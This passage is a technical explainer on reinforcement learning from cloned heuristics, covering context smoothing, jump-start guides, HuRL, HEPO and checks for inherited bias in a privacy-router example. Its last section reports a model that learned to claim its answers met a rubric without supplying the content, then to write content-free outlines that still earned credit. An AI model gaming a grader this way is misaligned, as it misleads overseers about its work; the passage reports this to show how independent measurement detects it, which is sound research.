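PostBC, described earlier, adds noise to actions where the demonstrations leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. Hong and colleagues instead add random noise to the policy's input, the description of the situation, during cloning. They also give the policy the noise level. With no noise, the policy imitates precisely. As the noise increases, similar situations become hard to tell apart, so the policy mixes the actions that suit each of them. With maximum noise, the input contains no information about the situation, and the policy chooses each action as often as it occurs in the whole dataset.

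Their main theorem gives a limit on how different the policy's behaviour can be in two situations c and c′:

$$\mathrm{TV}\left(p_\sigma(\cdot\mid c),\,p_\sigma(\cdot\mid c')\right)\le\frac{\mathbb E\lVert w\rVert}{\sigma}\,\lVert c-c'\rVert$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when two sets of action probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. σ is the scale of the noise, and w is standard normal noise. If a single number describes each situation, E‖w‖ is about 0.8. For two situations 0.5 apart, the TV between their action probabilities is then at most 0.4 when σ = 1 and at most 0.2 when σ = 2. The action probabilities can differ more when the situations are further apart.

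During fine-tuning, a second policy learns how much noise to use at each step. In one real-robot task, the cloned policy almost always reached for a carrot when it should have picked up a sausage. After training, the system used a lot of noise while approaching the objects and less once it held the sausage, because the clone could already put an object in a pot.

On the simulated cube task where neither PostBC nor ordinary cloning had succeeded before fine-tuning, the method reached a success rate near 100%, about three times that of the best competing method. It also learned three real-robot tasks almost perfectly, each in under an hour, while a method that steered an ordinary clone learned none of them. Hong and colleagues warn that actions borrowed from other situations can be unsafe and suggest a safety filter. They also consider the method too slow for many practical tasks.

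Context smoothing could work even when the rule is perfectly consistent, a case where PostBC can't help much. The privacy rule never sends out an address, but it sends out many other chunks. If 70% of all its labels are "remote", a router with completely blurred input would send out the address 70% of the time. It would also send out other private details at that rate, which is unacceptable if the training queries come from real users. Smoothing also can't produce an action that the rule never takes, such as deleting the private details and sending the rest.

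Using different labellers is a more direct way to introduce alternatives. Suppose the privacy rule labels nine documents in ten, and a second rule, which sends out addresses whenever the question mentions distance, labels the rest. The clone would then send out the address on about 10% of clinic questions, which by the earlier estimate is often enough for a short training run to learn the exception. The second rule can make mistakes as long as they lower the reward, but it doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

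The second rule's labels also can't be too rare. In the key-and-hammer game, fine-tuning within the standard budget failed when too few of the examples showed a timely switch.

Developers who know which cases are rare can add examples of them, as Cai and colleagues did with hard mathematics problems. But fine-tuning can still remove the behaviour those examples teach, as it did when the medical agent learned to question high-risk patients and then largely stopped.

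Generated examples can also help preserve coverage. *Beyond Validation Loss* describes a model that learns from the demonstrations to generate new observation-action pairs. Adding these pairs preserved large-k pass@k during long cloning without lowering average success. If the demonstrations all came from one fixed rule, though, the generated pairs would presumably repeat its mistakes.

### Using the heuristic as a guide

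A developer can also let the rule act for part of each attempt without training the new policy to copy it. Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, use a fixed *guide*, which may be a script, and a separate learning policy:

1. The guide acts for the first h steps of an attempt, and the learner acts for the rest. At first, h is large, so the learner starts close to the goal.
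2. The learner trains on the resulting rewards.
3. When the combined policy does well enough, the developer reduces h, and the learner takes over earlier.
4. When h reaches zero, the learner performs the whole task.

*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains this as replacing the task's starting states with easier ones. The guide doesn't need to choose good actions everywhere, but it does need to visit the states that the best policy visits. If the best policy visits no state more than C times as often as the guide does, the shortfall after T attempts is at most of order

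$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}\,A}{T^{1/2}}$$

for H steps, S states and A actions. Simple random exploration without a guide can need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with H. The ratio C is a version of the distribution mismatch coefficient discussed earlier.

The benefit was largest when good demonstrations were scarce. With only 20 demonstrations of a simulated grasping task, a clone succeeded 19% of the time. Reinforcement learning that stored the demonstrations in its training data never succeeded, while the same algorithm with the clone as a guide reached 91%. With 20,000 demonstrations, all three methods reached between 92% and 95%. On a door-opening task with the full dataset, however, the guide lowered the score from 50.2 to 28.5.

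Choosing h at random for each attempt worked about as well in the end as reducing it gradually, so starting from useful states seems to matter more than the order in which the learner sees them.

For the router, suppose the rule makes the first 18 choices, each correct with probability 0.9, and an untrained learner makes the last two by coin flip. About one attempt in 27 would pass, instead of one in a million. If the rule wrongly keeps an address local in chunk 3, no attempt at that document can pass until the learner takes over that chunk. The learner has never copied the rule's label for it and is free to try both actions. But if it has already learned from other documents to keep addresses local, it may have picked up the same bias from the reward.

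Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that the final policy can inherit biases from the guide. They also note that, in an extreme case, a guide that stands still in a maze could make learning slower than random exploration would.

### Using it as a value estimate

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a heuristic h(s) that estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from state s. Their method, HuRL, changes both the reward and the discount factor:

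$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb E[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma$$

At λ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward and the estimate for the next state, while at λ = 1 it ignores the estimate and solves the original task. With γ = 0.99, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 shortens the effective horizon 1/(1 − λγ) from 100 steps to about 17, which makes credit assignment easier.

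The loss relative to the best policy is exactly the sum of two terms:

$$\text{Regret}=\lambda\left(\tilde V^*(d_0)-\tilde V^\pi(d_0)\right)+\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\gamma}\left(\tilde V^*(d^\pi)-\tilde V^\pi(d^\pi)\right)$$

$$\text{Bias}=V^*(d_0)-\tilde V^*(d_0)+\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\left[h(s')-\tilde V^*(s')\right]$$

V is an expected return, a star marks the best policy, and a tilde marks the altered task. d_0 denotes the starting states, and d^π denotes the states that the agent's policy visits. Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy in the altered task. Bias measures how much return is lost by solving that task instead of the original one. A low λ makes the regret easier to reduce but can increase the bias. The bias is zero at λ = 1, so HuRL normally raises λ during training.

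The heuristic needs to rank states well, and adding a constant to all its values has no effect. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten states. The values of a random policy made a good heuristic because they rose towards the goal. A short-sighted policy collected more reward than the random one, but its values made a bad heuristic. With λ = 0.5, only the good heuristic led to the best policy.

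On a simulated reaching task with a sparse reward, HuRL used an estimate based on the distance to the target and learned much faster than an algorithm that struggled without it. On a hopping task with frequent rewards, however, the best setting held λ at about 0.95 throughout training, and raising it above 0.98 reduced performance. Removing all bias therefore did not give the best results within the training budget.

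The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover a behaviour it has stopped trying. If the estimate always falls when an address leaves the user's machine, a low λ could make the agent very unlikely to send one. Raising λ to 1 would restore the correct objective, but wouldn't by itself make the agent try sending addresses again.

### Using it as a reward to outperform

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, treat the heuristic as an extra reward. Their method, HEPO, trains two policies. One, π_H, maximizes the heuristic return H alone. The other maximizes the sum of H and the task return J, subject to doing at least as well as π_H on the task:

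$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi)+H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J(\pi_H)$$

In practice, the second policy receives a reward of (1 + α)r + h at each step, where r is the task reward and h is the heuristic reward. The weight α rises when this policy does worse than π_H on the task and falls when it does better. Each policy makes half of the attempts, and both learn from all of them.

On 29 simulated robotics tasks, a HEPO run had a 62% chance of beating a run that used only the benchmark's carefully designed heuristic reward. Lee and colleagues also asked twelve graduate students to write reward functions for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. On a scale where training with the expert-designed reward scores 1, HEPO averaged 0.94 with the students' rewards and PPO averaged 0.44, after excluding the highest and lowest quarters of runs. HEPO outperformed PPO with nine of the twelve reward functions.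 Two of the twelve had the wrong sign and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

HuRL scored 0 in that comparison, but it apparently received the students' step-by-step rewards in place of the long-term estimates it was designed for.

A policy trained with HEPO can still keep an error from the heuristic. Suppose the heuristic adds 0.5 for keeping an address local, and sending it out would raise the task return by 0.3. The sum J + H then favours keeping it local. Since π_H also keeps it local, the second policy can do the same and still satisfy the constraint. The constraint prevents the heuristic from lowering task performance below that of π_H, but it doesn't rule out every mistake. Lee and colleagues note that HEPO isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and that training two policies may take too much memory for large language models.

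### Checks for inherited bias

A developer can look for inherited bias in four ways:

1. *Train from another starting point.* If a preference appears after a warm start but not after training from the original model or from a clone of a different rule, the labels probably caused it. The comparison needs several random seeds and should cover behaviour as well as scores. If every run shows the preference, the reward or the pretraining may be responsible. A run that never learns the task says little either way.

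2. *Track how often the policy takes actions that the rule forbids.* The developer can read these probabilities directly from the network, before and during fine-tuning. With sampling alone, an action that never appears in 1,000 attempts could still have a probability of about 0.3%. If a useful exception is becoming rarer, the developer can add examples or reduce the restraint before spending the rest of the training budget.

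3. *Report results by subgroup.* For the router, this means separate scores for questions that need an address, a birth date or a diagnosis. Each group has to be large enough. With a success rate of one half, the standard error is about 13 percentage points for 14 cases and 3.5 points for 200.

4. *Measure success independently of the labeller and the training reward.* This is the only one of the four checks that can expose an error shared by both, such as a private detail that one detector misses everywhere. Stable training is no substitute. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes experiments that add a persistent bias to the training signal while keeping a separate measure of the truth, and finds that learning can settle on a wrong result.

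*OPD Before RL* shows how much an independent measure can change a comparison between training methods. On science questions, the model with an ordinary supervised start increasingly claimed that its answers were complete and met the rubric, without providing the required content. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for the model that started from distillation. The supervised examples came from a teacher instructed to maximize the rubric score, and Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the habit came from those examples and was amplified by reinforcement learning.

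They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for such claims. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. Removing the teacher prompt's instruction to maximize the score didn't solve the problem. In that run, the model learned to write outlines that earned credit without the content, a different fault that a search for the original phrases could easily miss.
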